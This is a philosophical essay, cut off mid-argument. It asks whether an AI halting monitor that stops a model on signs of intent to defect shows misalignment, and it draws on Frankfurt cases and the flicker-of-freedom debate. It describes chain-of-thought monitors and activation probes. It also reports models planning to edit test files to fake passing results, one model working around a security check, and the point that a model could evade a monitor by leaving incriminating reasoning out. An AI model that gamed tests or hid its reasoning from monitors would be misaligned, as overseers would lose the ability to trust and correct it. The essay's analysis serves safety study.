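# Stopping an AI on signs that it intends to defect: is the detected intent itself misalignment?

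## Monitors that stop a model and the Frankfurt case they resemble

AI companies now let language models work for hours or days at a time with access to files, tools and networks, and they run other software to watch for trouble. Some of this software is a *halting monitor*, which stops the model when it detects a chosen sign that tends to come before misbehavior, such as a pattern in the model's internal activity or a sentence in its written reasoning. Stopping the model early prevents harm, but it leaves the puzzle of how to judge a model that has not yet done anything wrong. Philosophers have worked on a closely related puzzle since 1969, when Harry Frankfurt published a thought experiment about a man who steps in only if someone else is about to choose wrongly.

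Suppose a company asks a coding model to repair a function that fails six of its tests. After two failed repairs, the model writes in its working notes that it could edit the test file so that the six tests pass whatever the function returns. A second model, which reads the notes as they appear, flags the sentence, and the system pauses the session before anything in the test file has changed. An engineer gets an alert with the notes attached.

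She knows that the model wrote a sentence about cheating, but because of the pause, nobody will see whether it would have cheated. It might have made the edit at once, or it might have dismissed the idea two lines later and reported that the function was beyond its ability, as an honest programmer might after the same passing thought.

Here, a model *defects* when it acts against what its principals, the people it works for, want or permit. A model is misaligned, roughly, if its own aims or dispositions tend towards defection. So the engineer's question is whether the alarm shows misalignment or only something that often accompanies it.

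### What the monitors read

Runs like this one have real counterparts. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) lists subverting tests in coding tasks among the misbehavior the company had caught by reading its models' reasoning. The text a model writes while working towards an answer is its *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, and a *chain-of-thought monitor* is a second model that reads the trace and flags signs of misbehavior. The monitor can be the weaker of the two models. In *CoT Monitoring*, the paper behind OpenAI's post, GPT-4o could catch cheating by the stronger o3-mini, and reading traces could work far better than watching actions and outputs alone. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), about forty researchers, including Korbak and Balesni, describe the purpose as monitoring for the intent to misbehave, and concede that some misbehavior gets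 through. This sort of monitor relies on what the model writes down. As OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) points out, a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out.

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. It scores how likely it is that some property, such as deception, is present, without needing the model to write anything. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) treats probes and prompted language models as the two common ways of monitoring one AI system with another.

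Companies combine the two. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described a monitor that follows a long session from start to finish, looks for signs that the model is bypassing a limit, and can pause the session and alert the user. If the alarm is false, the user can let the model continue. A month later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described probes that run on every token (a word or piece of a word) the model produces and flag activity for slower, more expensive systems to investigate. For the most serious alerts, the company expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* describes the four layers the system had by late October. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*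 adds that the first-layer probes allow some false alarms so that they miss less, and that internal coding traffic skips them and goes straight to a model that reads recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.

A real stop therefore seldom depends on one sign from one monitor. By the time a job is stopped, a probe may have fired, a second model may have read the trace, and a person may have looked too. Treating all of this as a single monitor and a single sign is convenient, and it loses little unless the question is how reliable the sign is.

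### Jones, Black and the twitch

In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) rejected the *principle of alternate possibilities*, which holds that a person is morally responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. The principle is attractive because most people would excuse a bank clerk who opens the safe at gunpoint, and the obvious explanation is that the clerk had no choice. Frankfurt observed that practically nobody had questioned the principle, and that philosophers with very different theories of free will used it as common ground.

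Frankfurt separated two things that normally occur together. When the clerk opens the safe at gunpoint, the threat both makes refusal impossible and causes the clerk to open it. But some circumstance might make an act unavoidable without helping to bring it about. If such cases exist, one can ask whether people are excused because they could not have avoided the act or because the circumstance made them do it.

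Suppose that a man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain act but would rather not reveal himself. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind, and intervenes only if it becomes clear that Jones is going to decide on something else. Frankfurt lets the reader choose the method, which could be a terrible threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of the nerves. Whatever the method, Jones would decide on the act Black wants and perform it. In fact, Jones decides on that act for his own reasons and carries it out, so Black never intervenes.

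Jones could not have done otherwise, because Black would have seen to that. Yet it seems wrong to excuse him. Without Black, Jones would have done the same thing for the same reasons, so Black's presence doesn't seem to make him any less (or more) responsible. Frankfurt concluded that the principle should be replaced with a weaker one, under which people are not responsible for an act if they did it *only because* they could not have done otherwise. The clerk meets that condition, but Jones doesn't. A *Frankfurt case* is any story in which a backup ensures that someone acts in a certain way, but they do so on their own and the backup stays idle.

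For the story to work, Black must know in advance what Jones will decide, and Frankfurt explains in a footnote how he could. Suppose Jones has often faced the same choice between two acts, A and B, and his face has always twitched when he was about to decide on A and never when he was about to decide on B. Anyone who knows this can predict his decision by watching his face. Frankfurt grants that there must be some causal link between Jones's state at the time of the twitch and what he does afterwards. But he places the twitch in a phase before the decision, and adds that the story does not require still earlier events to have determined that phase. In another footnote he allows a programmed machine to take Black's place, so the case is closer to a software monitor than it might seem. The twitch has never been wrong, though, which makes its record far better than any real monitor's. OpenAI's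 probes, for example, raise false alarms by design.

Later versions of the story specify the order of events. *Responsibility and Self-Expression* (Fischer 1999) describes Jones in a voting booth with a device that Black has secretly implanted in his brain. A neurological pattern appears at t1, Jones chooses a candidate at t2, and he votes at t3. If the pattern is the one that precedes a vote for the Democrat, the device just keeps monitoring, but if it is the one that precedes a vote for the other candidate, the device electrically stimulates his brain to make him choose the Democrat and vote accordingly. *The Frankfurt-Style Cases* (Fischer 2012) replaces the neurological pattern with a raised left or right eyebrow. An event that an observer uses to predict a decision before it happens is called a *prior sign*, or *sign* for short.

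The coding run follows the same timeline. The sentence about the test file appears at t1, the model settles on the edit at t2, and the edit would come at t3. For a language model, t2 is partly an idealization. Traces and tool calls can carry timestamps, but no entry in the record marks a decision, and it is far from obvious that the decision always happens at a single moment. The timeline is still useful because it matters a good deal whether the monitor's evidence comes before or after t2.

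### What a sign may be

We can know that a sign predicts defection without knowing what the sign is. It could be any of four things, some of which count more heavily against the model than others.

The weakest is a *mere correlate*, something that accompanies defection without being any part of wanting or planning it. Jones's twitch is one example, and nobody would reproach him for it. Fischer's neurological pattern is another, and Fischer stresses that Jones has no voluntary control over it. A probe could easily pick up a correlate like these. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which is collecting the reward for a task without doing what the task was for. The signal might represent the plan to cheat, or it might reflect something more innocent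 than the knowledge claimed in the title, such as that the tests look easy to game. An honest model could register that too.

An *inclination* comes next, meaning a pull towards an act that the agent has not settled on. In Fischer's 2012 version of the story, the chip in Jones's brain reacts to any inclination to vote for the wrong candidate. In Frankfurt's version, Black waits until it is clear what Jones is going to decide. The difference may not matter much to the argument about free will, but it matters a lot for a monitor, because people often have inclinations they would never act on, and models might too. A monitor that reacts to inclinations will stop models that would have decided against cheating as well as models that would have cheated.

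An *intention* is a commitment to an act that guides further planning until the agent carries the act out or gives it up. This definition follows Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the most useful account here. For Bratman, a desire, however strong, is a potential influence on what someone does and still has to compete with their other desires, while an intention settles the matter. Someone who intends to play basketball this afternoon, rather than merely wanting to, has stopped weighing whether to play and will normally go when the time comes. Until then, they have to work out how to get to the court, can't also plan to be at the dentist, and won't reopen the question without some new reason.

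That gives the engineer something to look for. A bare remark that the tests could be edited fits an inclination, but it also fits a model that is merely listing its options. If the model goes on to work out which checks to change, considers whether anyone will review the file, and drops the honest repairs because the edit makes them unnecessary, the trace shows the marks of an intention (assuming that it reflects what actually drives the model, which is disputed). OpenAI's July 2026 report describes a real example. A security check blocked a model's first attempt to get at solutions that other systems had submitted privately. The model then found a way around the check, and stated both in its trace and to the user that this was the point of what it was doing. On Bratman's account, we would expect an agent that intends something to look for new means in this way when the old ones fail. A monitor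 that fires at the first suspicious sentence will often have no such evidence, because the earlier it stops the model, the less there is in the trace to separate an intention from a stray thought.

The last possibility is the *start of an attempt*. The model opens the test file and rewrites the first check, and the monitor fires before the model saves anything. It would be odd to call this only a prediction, because the model has already begun to act.

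These stronger grades are harder to fit into the timeline, because deciding to do something ordinarily just is forming an intention to do it. A monitor that has really found an intention to edit the tests has therefore fired after t2, leaving only the act at t3 to predict. Bratman's account allows an exception, because people usually adopt partial plans and fill in the details later. A model might be committed at t1 to getting the tests to pass by whatever means, and decide only at t2 on this particular edit. A monitor that finds the earlier intention still fires before a decision, though a narrower one. Frankfurt, by contrast, deliberately kept the twitch outside the decision, so Black's evidence, though perfectly reliable, was weaker in kind than the evidence claimed for monitors said to detect intent.

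### Where a monitor differs from Black

In the usual version of the Frankfurt case, Jones does something wrong on his own while Black stands ready to make sure he does it. Frankfurt did not specify the act and mentioned the praise Jones might deserve for it, and Fischer has Jones vote for a Democrat, but much of the later debate is about blame, so writers tend to give Jones a misdeed. A halting monitor is meant to prevent the misdeed, and the model it watches usually behaves well on its own. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, gives OpenAI's figures for an earlier system that covered tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system, and no real conversation reached the highest level. That system reviewed runs afterwards, so halting cannot explain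 the small number, although the monitor may have missed things.

This reversal changes the argument. The worry about Jones is that having no alternative excuses him, whereas for a well-behaved model it is that good behavior means nothing, since the monitor would have stopped anything else. Frankfurt wrote about responsibility, but the engineer wants evidence about a system's dispositions. Applying his reasoning here therefore requires a premise he never had to defend, that such evidence, like responsibility, depends on what actually produced the behavior. If that is right, a monitor that never intervenes does not weaken the evidence from good conduct, provided it plays no other part in producing that conduct. Black is hidden from Jones, but a model may know about its monitor and behave well for that reason alone. It would then be more like another character in Frankfurt's paper, a man who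 has already decided to do what a threat demands but is so frightened by the threat that he forgets his decision and acts from fear.

Another difference is that Black *steers* Jones, making him decide as Black wants and then act on the decision, whereas the monitors described above only *halt* the model. For example, Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that a monitoring system ends a job by sending a request to Control Room, OpenAI's stopping mechanism, which blocks any further model output to the job within 35 seconds. This does not give the model a better intention. A stop before t2 prevents the decision, while a stop between t2 and t3 leaves the decision in place and prevents only the act. If the user reviews a paused session, judges the alarm false and lets the model continue, the model resumes from where it stopped.

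John Locke's older example is closer to a monitor that halts a model than Frankfurt's is. Fischer traces all such cases back to it. A man stays in a room of his own free will, not knowing that someone has locked the door. Had he wanted to leave, the lock would have kept him in without changing what he wanted. A model halted after it has decided to cheat is like a man who has decided to leave and tries the locked door. Frankfurt's paper contains a small precedent for judging a decision separately from the act. He says his frightened man may be fully responsible for his earlier decision, though hardly responsible for the act, which fear alone produced. The halted model also made a decision, but the monitor stopped it before it acted.

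The remaining difference, and the one that matters most to the engineer, is whether the backup intervenes. An *alarm run* is one in which the monitor fires and stops the model, and a *quiet run* is one in which it never fires. The backup in a Frankfurt case stays idle, so every Frankfurt case is a quiet run. Philosophers need the branch in which the backup intervenes only to establish that Jones had no way out, and they leave it hypothetical, though they sometimes judge it. Fischer says that in this branch Jones neither chooses nor acts freely, because the device produces both the choice and the vote, and so he is not responsible for either. But that verdict is about what Black's device makes Jones do. A halting monitor doesn't make the model do anything, so there is no manufactured act to excuse, and only the sign and whatever lay behind it are left to judge.

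Stopping the run also deprives the engineer of her best evidence about whether the alarm was right, which is what the model would have done next. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that safeguards that block a model limit what the company can learn about how the model would act without them.

There are at least four ways to answer her. Each draws on a position in the debate over Frankfurt's case, and each needs a separate argument to extend that position from the responsibility of persons to the alignment of models.

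- A detected intention is already misalignment, because the model formed it before the monitor did anything; this view builds on the *flicker of freedom*, the small alternative that Jones still has of showing the other sign.
- A sign that comes before the decision proves no fault, because it either leaves the model free to refrain or guarantees the decision in a way that begs the question, which is the choice that critics of Frankfurt press in the *dilemma defense*.
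- Only what actually moves the system counts, so an alarm matters for what it reveals about the reasons and processes at work in the model, whatever the model could or could not have done instead.
- There is no defection without an act, so a model that the monitor stops in time has not defected, whatever it intended.

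## The view that a detected intention is already misalignment

One answer to the engineer is that a model's intentions are enough to make it misaligned. If the model had already decided to rewrite her tests, it was working against her before the monitor stopped it, and the monitor only kept it from succeeding. She might still like to know whether it would have gone through with the edit, but she doesn't need to know that to judge that it was misaligned.

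Many alignment researchers define alignment in a way that favors this view. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), for example, Paul Christiano calls an AI aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. He compares it to a human assistant doing their best to help. Such an assistant may misunderstand an instruction or overlook a side effect and still be aligned, because the definition concerns motives, not knowledge or ability. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Christiano called this property *intent alignment* and added that a system is misaligned if it is not trying to do what we want.

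Under a definition like this, an assistant who tries to cheat and fails should still count as misaligned, since one who tries to help and fails counts as aligned. Christiano also distinguishes alignment from containment methods, such as locking an AI in a secure box, which handle an AI whose preferences differ from its operator's without reducing the difference. A halting monitor is also a containment method, since it stops the AI without changing its preferences.

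Suppose the company runs two copies of the coding model on the same repair, and both write the same notes, including a settled plan to rewrite the six tests. On one machine, the monitor pauses the run. On the other, the monitor has crashed, so the model saves the edited file and reports success. Few people would hesitate to call the second copy misaligned. It would be odd not to say the same of the first, since both had the same plan and differed only in whether a separate program was running.

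This comparison is imperfect, because the paused copy might have changed its mind a moment later. A defender of the view can admit this, because a later change of heart doesn't alter the earlier intention. Someone who plans a burglary for Friday and loses heart on Thursday still intended, on Wednesday, to commit it, though the change of heart is to their credit.

### The argument in steps

Defenders of the principle of alternate possibilities made a similar argument in reply to Frankfurt's case, in which Jones acts on his own while Black stands ready to make him act if he shows a sign that he won't. They pointed out that Jones could still have shown that sign. Fischer called this kind of alternative a *flicker of freedom*, though he thinks that flickers don't save the principle.

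For a halting monitor, the argument goes as follows:

1. The monitor stops some runs and lets others continue, so it must respond to something in the run.
2. That something could have occurred or not, and the monitor did not produce it.
3. So a model that cannot complete a defection can still begin one.
4. If what it begins is an intention to defect, it is already trying to do something that its principals don't want.
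5. By a motivational definition that is misalignment, and it is complete before the monitor acts.

The first three steps adapt what philosophers have said about Jones, and the other two are an extension that none of those philosophers proposed. They were asking when a person is to blame, and moving from blame to a claim about alignment requires something like Christiano's definition.

Step 2 also needs a weaker reading here than in the original debate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) points out that something can be possible without being in a person's power. It is logically possible for a skydiver who has just jumped to float in midair, but she is not able to. The dispute about Jones concerns blame, so it matters whether he had the power to show the other sign. The engineer only needs the sign to appear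 more often when the model intends to defect than when it doesn't, because she could learn nothing from a sign that appeared in every run. A model set up to produce the same text every time from the same starting point may never have had the power to do otherwise, but that doesn't make its plans any better.

### What Jones could still have done

*Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise*, a course text, gives the simplest version of the flicker argument. Black's device has to detect some prior sign to work, and Jones might have shown a different sign, so the future was not entirely closed to him.

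This is not much of a freedom when the sign is something like Frankfurt's twitch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists blushing, stumbling, sweating and unavoidable obsessive thoughts as things that happen to a person rather than things the person does. A twitch belongs on the same list, so although events could have gone differently, Jones could take neither credit nor blame for the difference.

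Loutensock explains in *Ginet’s Argument Against Frankfurt Cases* that, for Carl Ginet, the sign would matter if Jones could have avoided it, knew how to, and knew what it would lead to. Jones would then be responsible for letting the sign occur, though not for the killing that it made inevitable. He would be like someone who presses a doorbell knowing that it will set off a bomb.

A model is unlikely to meet Ginet's conditions for a pattern in its own activations, since it would have to know which pattern the probe reads. It might meet them for a sentence in its reasoning trace, though researchers disagree about how much models control what they write there. Either way, if anything counts against the model, it is what the sign indicates rather than the fact that the model showed it. A model that kept the plan but left out the sentence would avoid the sign, and the engineer would have more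 reason to worry about it.

That suggests looking for the alternative in Jones's mind. In many versions of the story, Black's device responds to a mental state that comes before the decision. Stump grants in *Alternative Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* that Jones can then seem able to form that state or not. If the state is the beginning of a decision to vote the other way, Jones could at least have begun to decide otherwise. Beginning to decide, unlike a twitch, sounds like something Jones would be doing.

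Stump built a case that removes even this. A neurosurgeon called Grey wants Jones to vote Republican and can monitor and trigger the firing of Jones's neurons. Each of Jones's possible decisions corresponds to a sequence of firings. The sequence for voting Republican always starts with neurons a, b and c, and the one for voting Democratic starts with x, y and z. If x, y and z fire, Grey's device immediately stops that sequence and starts the Republican one. As it happens, a, b and c fire, and Jones decides to vote Republican without the device intervening.

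Stump argues that if the device had stepped in, Jones would have performed no mental act at all, not even part of a Democratic decision. She compares this to recognizing her daughter across a crowded room, which feels instantaneous but depends on a long chain of processing from the retina to the cortex. If something interrupted that chain early on, she would have no experience of recognition, not even a partial one or a feeling that she had almost recognized her daughter. In the same way, Jones's only remaining alternative is that three other neurons might have fired.

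This relies on her assumption that a mental act exists only once the whole sequence has run, which she thinks only an extreme dualist would deny. (Decisions may not be as all-or-nothing as recognizing a face.) If she is right, monitors have a similar problem. OpenAI's probes run on every token, so a probe could fire when the computation that would have led to a plan has barely started. In that case there may have been no intention for the engineer to find evidence of, and step 4 would not apply.

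### Deciding on one's own

Another version of the argument doesn't depend on a sign. Peter van Inwagen suggested it in 1978, and Marjory Naylor worked it out in 1984. Naylor's example was a child who tells the truth when somebody would otherwise have forced him to. The child deserves credit for telling it *on his own*, which he might not have done.

Capes and Swenson (2016), in *Frankfurt cases*, defend this as the "fine-grained response". In their example, Jones is a trained assassin, and Black has put a device in his brain that will make him decide at a certain moment to kill Smith, unless he makes that decision on his own at that moment. He does make it on his own, meaning roughly that nothing outside him forced or coerced him. Jones couldn't have avoided deciding to kill Smith, but he could have avoided deciding on his own to do so, and Frankfurt himself conceded that this was in a way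 up to Jones. Capes and Swenson say that Jones is really to blame for deciding on his own, so the principle survives. Robinson (2019), in *Robust Flickers of Freedom*, argues similarly but allows that Jones may also be responsible for the decision itself, as a consequence of his responsibility for making it on his own.

Some critics think this distinction is too fine. They ask how Jones could be to blame for deciding on his own to kill Smith but not for deciding to kill him. Capes and Swenson answer that ordinary moral judgment already makes distinctions this fine. In their example, a man on a beach sees a child struggling in the water and can't be bothered to help. Unknown to him, sharks would have eaten him before he reached her. He is to blame for deciding not to help and for not even trying, but not for failing to save her, because he couldn't have.

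Capes and Swenson add that, because of the sharks, the man is to blame for fewer things, but he deserves as much blame as he would have in safe water. They take this distinction from Fischer, and it fits the two copies of the coding model well. The copy that the monitor paused did one fewer bad thing, since the test file never changed, but it doesn't follow that this copy is any better aligned than the other.

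### Whether the leftover alternative is robust

Fischer objects that finding an alternative is not enough. People who think responsibility requires alternatives usually think so because choosing among them gives a person control, so any alternative left to Jones must help explain why he is responsible. Philosophers call an alternative that can do this *robust*. Since Jones does nothing freely in the branch where Black steps in, Fischer finds it hard to see how adding that branch could give Jones control he otherwise lacked, and compares the idea to alchemy.

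Derk Pereboom has proposed more detailed conditions, which Cyr, in *The Robustness Requirement on Alternative Possibilities*, quotes from a book of 2014. For someone who has done something wrong, an alternative is robust only if it meets both of these:

- The person could instead have voluntarily acted, or refrained from acting, in a way that would have left them blameless.
- They were sensitive to the fact that they could do this, and to the fact that they would then be blameless, or probably would be.

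A burglar who ignores a ringing phone on his way out illustrates the second condition. If he had answered, which would have been easy, he would have learned that the house he meant to rob had burned down, and he would have stayed at home. But he had no idea that answering would keep him from the burglary, so his failure to answer can't be part of the reason he deserves blame. Pereboom's own Frankfurt case, Tax Evasion, leaves its agent only with an alternative that fails these conditions, and Jones's twitch fails both.

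Capes and Swenson think that deciding on one's own does better. They describe Marla, who is wondering whether to go to a party. At one moment she hasn't decided to go, to stay at home, or to put off deciding. If she had the power to decide just then and nobody interfered, it seems right to say that she freely avoided deciding. They argue that Jones is in the same position in the branch where Black steps in, because the device doesn't prevent him from deciding on his own. His failure to decide triggers the device. Robinson agrees that an omission can be a robust alternative even if it isn't intentional.

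Cyr replies that Jones, unlike Marla, doesn't know what his options are. As far as Jones can tell, he can decide to kill Smith, decide not to, or put off the decision. He could not have been expected to consider leaving it to a device in his brain. Cyr compares him to a driver who unknowingly backs over a kitten sleeping behind the tire. The driver is not to blame, and it would be strange even to say that he ran over it freely. Cyr also doubts that Jones omits anything, since a person who isn't doing a handstand is not omitting to do one unless something calls for it.

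Cyr rejects a weaker requirement that defenders of the flicker might propose, on which an alternative counts as long as it gives Jones some way of not being responsible, whether or not he would be acting freely. Suppose something causally determines a person to act as they do, and they are therefore not responsible. If we add a slight chance that they will be incapacitated at the last moment, things could go differently, but the person has no more control than before. Someone who thinks that alternatives are what make people free can't be satisfied with alternatives of this sort.

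Cyr seems to have the stronger argument, because Pereboom's second condition is about whether Jones knew what else he could have done. Capes and Swenson point out that Jones presumably knew he was deciding without coercion, even though he had never heard of the device, but this helps to show only that he knew what he was doing.

### Trying to remove the alternative

Stump also objects to this version. She thinks its defenders must treat deciding on one's own as a separate action from simply deciding. If it isn't separate, Jones does the same thing whether or not Grey intervenes, so he has no alternative action. If it is, it must correspond to a sequence of neural firings in Jones's brain, like any other mental act, and Grey could set off that sequence too. We could no longer describe the act as one that Jones did on his own, but Stump holds that it would be the same act under another description.

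She also reverses the story. This time Grey makes Jones decide to vote Republican, but if Grey hadn't, Jones would have decided the same thing on his own. If deciding on one's own is a separate action, then Jones had an alternative action. But surely he could rightly say afterwards that he couldn't have done otherwise.

Capes replied to Stump in *The Flicker of Freedom* (2014), and he and Swenson say in a footnote to a later paper that they think she merged two positions. Some philosophers hold that a decision produced by the device would be a different decision from the one Jones actually makes, because its history would be so different. On the fine-grained response, the decision may be the same in both branches, and Jones is to blame for the fact that he made it unforced. Similarly, a suspect can give the same confession freely or under threat, and we wouldn't say that volunteering it is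 a second act.

This resolves the dilemma as Stump states it, but she could still reasonably object that the principle of alternate possibilities concerns what a person could have *done*. If the branches differ only in how Jones's decision came about, it isn't obvious that he could have done anything else. Stump says much the same in a note on the philosopher William Rowe, who also denies that causing one's own decision is a further action.

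*Moral Responsibility, Alternative Possibilities, and Acting on One's Own* (Stockdale 2022) is the most recent attempt to remove the alternative. In its example, a very forgetful man called Gary starts a process in his own brain that will make him decide, after work, to take his wife out to dinner for their anniversary, unless he reaches that decision by himself at the same moment. He then forgets about it. In the evening he remembers the anniversary and decides unaided to take her out. Stockdale concludes that Gary would have decided on his own either way, because he had set up the process himself and nobody else would have been forcing him.

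Whether that follows depends on what "on his own" means. Robinson takes it to mean that nothing causally forced the person or interfered with him, regardless of who arranged any forcing. In 2019 he noted that if Jones had asked Black to force him, Jones would not be acting on his own when Black did so, although he might be responsible because of the arrangement. In 2023 he made the same argument directly against Stockdale, and it is persuasive. Someone who pays friends to drag him onto a roller coaster if he hesitates has arranged his own ride, but if they drag him on, he doesn't get on by himself. The phrase hardly matters anyway, because Gary might have needed forcing and didn't, and that difference remains whatever we call it.

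### The robustness question turned round

The flicker has survived attempts to eliminate it, but there is still serious doubt about whether it can do what its defenders want. A halting monitor raises a different question about it. In the usual Frankfurt case, Jones does the wrong thing, and the flicker belongs to a better course of events that never took place. Philosophers ask whether that alternative is significant enough that taking it could have cleared him. In an alarm run, the sign has already occurred and belongs to the worse course of events, so the engineer asks whether it is significant enough to count against the model.

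Pereboom's conditions can be adapted to her question, though he didn't write them for it. The sign, or what it reveals, should be something the model did rather than something that merely happened inside it, and without it the model should not have been at fault. The model should also have been sensitive to the fact that its principals wouldn't want what it was setting out to do.

A mere correlate of defection is not misalignment, for the same reason the twitch is not. An inclination to defect is only slightly stronger grounds for calling the model misaligned, since a human assistant who feels like leaving early but stays to finish the work has been trying to help all along. The model has decided against helping only once it intends to defect. If it has already begun the edit, the case for calling it misaligned is at least as strong.

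Even an intention may fail the second condition. Christiano imagines an AI that buys apples because it thinks its operator likes them, when the operator actually prefers oranges. He counts it as aligned because it is trying to do what the operator wants, even though it is wrong about what that is. A coding model might likewise intend to rewrite six tests because it believes they are out of date and the engineer would want them corrected. A monitor that flagged this intention as misalignment would correctly identify the planned edit but misclassify the model. Capes and Swenson make a related distinction between acting on your own and acting of your own free will. If you kill a neighbor by stirring poison into her tea, having blamelessly mistaken it for sugar, you have killed her on your own but not of your own free will.

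For this reason, the most telling part of a trace may be the model's reasoning about oversight. If the model considers whether anyone will review the file, or how to word its report so that the engineer doesn't look, it probably knows that she would object. A plan to change the tests doesn't show this on its own.

Reversing the question also removes much of the difficulty for the flicker theorists. Fischer objected that Jones does nothing freely once Black takes over, but a monitor that only halts the model never takes over, and the model formed its intention before the halt. Cyr objected that Jones had never heard of Black, but a model can know what it is planning without knowing about its monitor, so ignorance of the monitor would be no defense.

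Michael McKenna, whom Cyr also quotes, counts an alternative as robust only if we would learn something different from it about the moral quality of the person's conduct, and only if it was within the person's control. The engineer clearly needs something like the first condition, but it is less clear that she needs the second. Capes and Swenson themselves separate blame from disapproval, and say that we can rightly judge someone malevolent or careless because of what they did while leaving open whether it was their fault. Judging a model misaligned looks more like this kind of disapproval than like blame. If so, an intention can count against a model that had no power to avoid forming it. This claim goes well beyond what any defender of the flicker would say about Jones's guilt, and the engineer can make it only because she isn't asking about guilt.

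### Why a flicker is not enough

Still, the mere existence of a flicker is not evidence of misalignment. Monitors always fire in response to something, so there is a flicker behind every alarm, including the false ones. For example, a crude monitor might halt any run in which the words "edit" and "tests" appear in the same sentence. A model that writes "I must not edit the tests" would set it off. The model might have put the thought differently, or not had it, so steps 1 to 3 hold, but it was reminding itself to behave. If a flicker were enough to show misalignment, a company could make its models worse just by installing a more sensitive monitor.

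The argument therefore depends entirely on the "if" in step 4, and a critic can still raise an objection there. We don't ordinarily say that a person who intends to play basketball this afternoon is already trying to play. Christiano's definition uses the word "trying", so a critic could accept it and still insist that a model with an unexecuted plan has not yet tried anything. The natural reply is that planning takes effort too, and a model that is working out which checks to change is already using its abilities against the engineer. This is convincing for a model that is partway through preparing, but less so for one that has only just decided. Christiano's emphasis on motives suggests that he would count both, but he doesn't discuss the case.

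He admits that it is unclear how to apply words like "intention" and "motive" to an AI system. He thinks it is a mistake to assume that a model intends whatever its training rewarded, because evolution optimized people for reproductive fitness without making that their motive. So the company has to look for evidence of the model's intentions in the run itself, rather than infer them from what it rewarded.

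The argument may show that an intention to defect is enough for misalignment, but a model can also be misaligned without having formed one. Suppose a probe becomes so quick that it always halts the model at the equivalent of Stump's x, y and z, before there is any intention. By the reasoning in step 4, that model has done nothing wrong in any of its runs. Yet if the company switched the probe off, the model might cheat whenever a test proved difficult, and a model with that disposition is misaligned even if it is always halted before it forms an intention.

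On this view, if the notes show that the model decided to fake the result knowing the engineer wouldn't want it, she can count that as misalignment without finding out what would have happened next. A remark that the model *could* edit the test file isn't enough.

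## The view that a sign before the decision proves no fault

The engineer's second possible answer is that a sign before the decision proves no fault. She can hold a settled intention against her model, but the monitor may have fired at t1, before the decision due at t2. It would then have stopped an undecided model, and it is hard to see what she could accuse that model of.

This answer draws on the *dilemma defense*, an objection to Frankfurt cases that use a prior sign. Critics ask whether the sign Black uses to predict Jones's decision also guarantees that decision, and argue that the case fails either way. Robert Kane sketched the objection in a footnote in 1985, and he, David Widerker and Carl Ginet developed it in the mid-1990s. Cain (2014), in *The Kane-Widerker Objection to Frankfurt Examples*, reports that most philosophers seem to regard it as the most pressing difficulty for such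 cases.

### Two ways for the story to fail

Fischer sides with Frankfurt, but he states the problem clearly, and Widerker and Goetz (2012) quote his statement at length in *Fischer against the Dilemma Defense*. Black wants Jones to vote for Obama rather than McCain. At t1, Jones's left brow furrows involuntarily. This typically happens when he is going to choose the Democrat, so Black leaves him alone. At t2 Jones decides to vote for Obama, and at t3 he does.

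Suppose the furrowed brow doesn't guarantee the decision, however reliable it has been in the past. Jones could then still begin to decide on McCain after t1, when Black has already seen the sign and relaxed. Jones may well be responsible for his vote, but he also had an alternative, so his case is not a counterexample to the principle of alternate possibilities.

Now suppose that the brow, or whatever causes it, does guarantee the decision. The story then assumes *determinism*, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. *Incompatibilists* hold that nobody is morally responsible if determinism is true. Frankfurt's defenders most need to persuade incompatibilists, who have no reason to agree that this Jones is responsible. Insisting that he is would assume what the story is supposed to establish.

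Kane argues that if nothing settles Jones's choice until he makes it, Black can't know it in advance. Black can either wait until it is too late to intervene or act beforehand to ensure the choice, which makes him responsible for it instead of Jones. In Widerker's example, Jones blushes at t1 and decides at t2 to kill Smith. Widerker asks whether the blush indicates that conditions sufficient to cause the decision are already in place. Ginet also argues that a backup might guarantee that Jones decides by a certain time without guaranteeing that he decides at the moment he actually does. Loutensock thinks Frankfurt's defenders can easily escape Ginet's version of the objection by expanding the example, but the expansions so far have been difficult.

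If the sentence about the tests doesn't guarantee the edit, the engineer's alarm isn't proof that the model would have made it. That is enough for Frankfurt's critics, because their principle holds as long as Jones *could* have decided otherwise, however unlikely that was. But the engineer, whose case none of these philosophers had in mind, also cares about how likely the edit was. If 99 in 100 models that write such a sentence go on to cheat, she has good reason to distrust hers, even though it might have been the exception.

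If the sentence does guarantee the edit, the complaint about begging the question is about blame. Whether determinism affects a verdict on alignment is a separate question. She wanted to know whether the model was going to cheat, and on the face of it she has learned that it was.

So she can conclude from the dilemma only that a sign can't prove the model was going to defect unless it guarantees defection. She can learn more from the replies to the dilemma. Frankfurt's defenders have spent decades looking for ways to make a decision impossible without relying on a sign that guarantees the opposite decision, and a monitor can work in some of the same ways.

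### Assuming determinism openly

Fischer first tried to argue that Black's presence was enough by itself to leave Jones without alternatives. Stewart Goetz pointed out in 2005 that no sign could be infallible unless something already determined what Jones would do, so Black couldn't close off the alternatives without help from determinism. Fischer conceded this, according to Cohen, in *Fischer’s Deterministic Frankfurt-Style Argument*. In 2010 he tried a different approach, in which he assumes determinism but never asserts that Jones is responsible:

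1. Determinism holds, Jones's left brow furrows, and he votes for Obama while Black stays idle.
2. For the moment, we leave open whether determinism on its own takes away the ability to choose otherwise.
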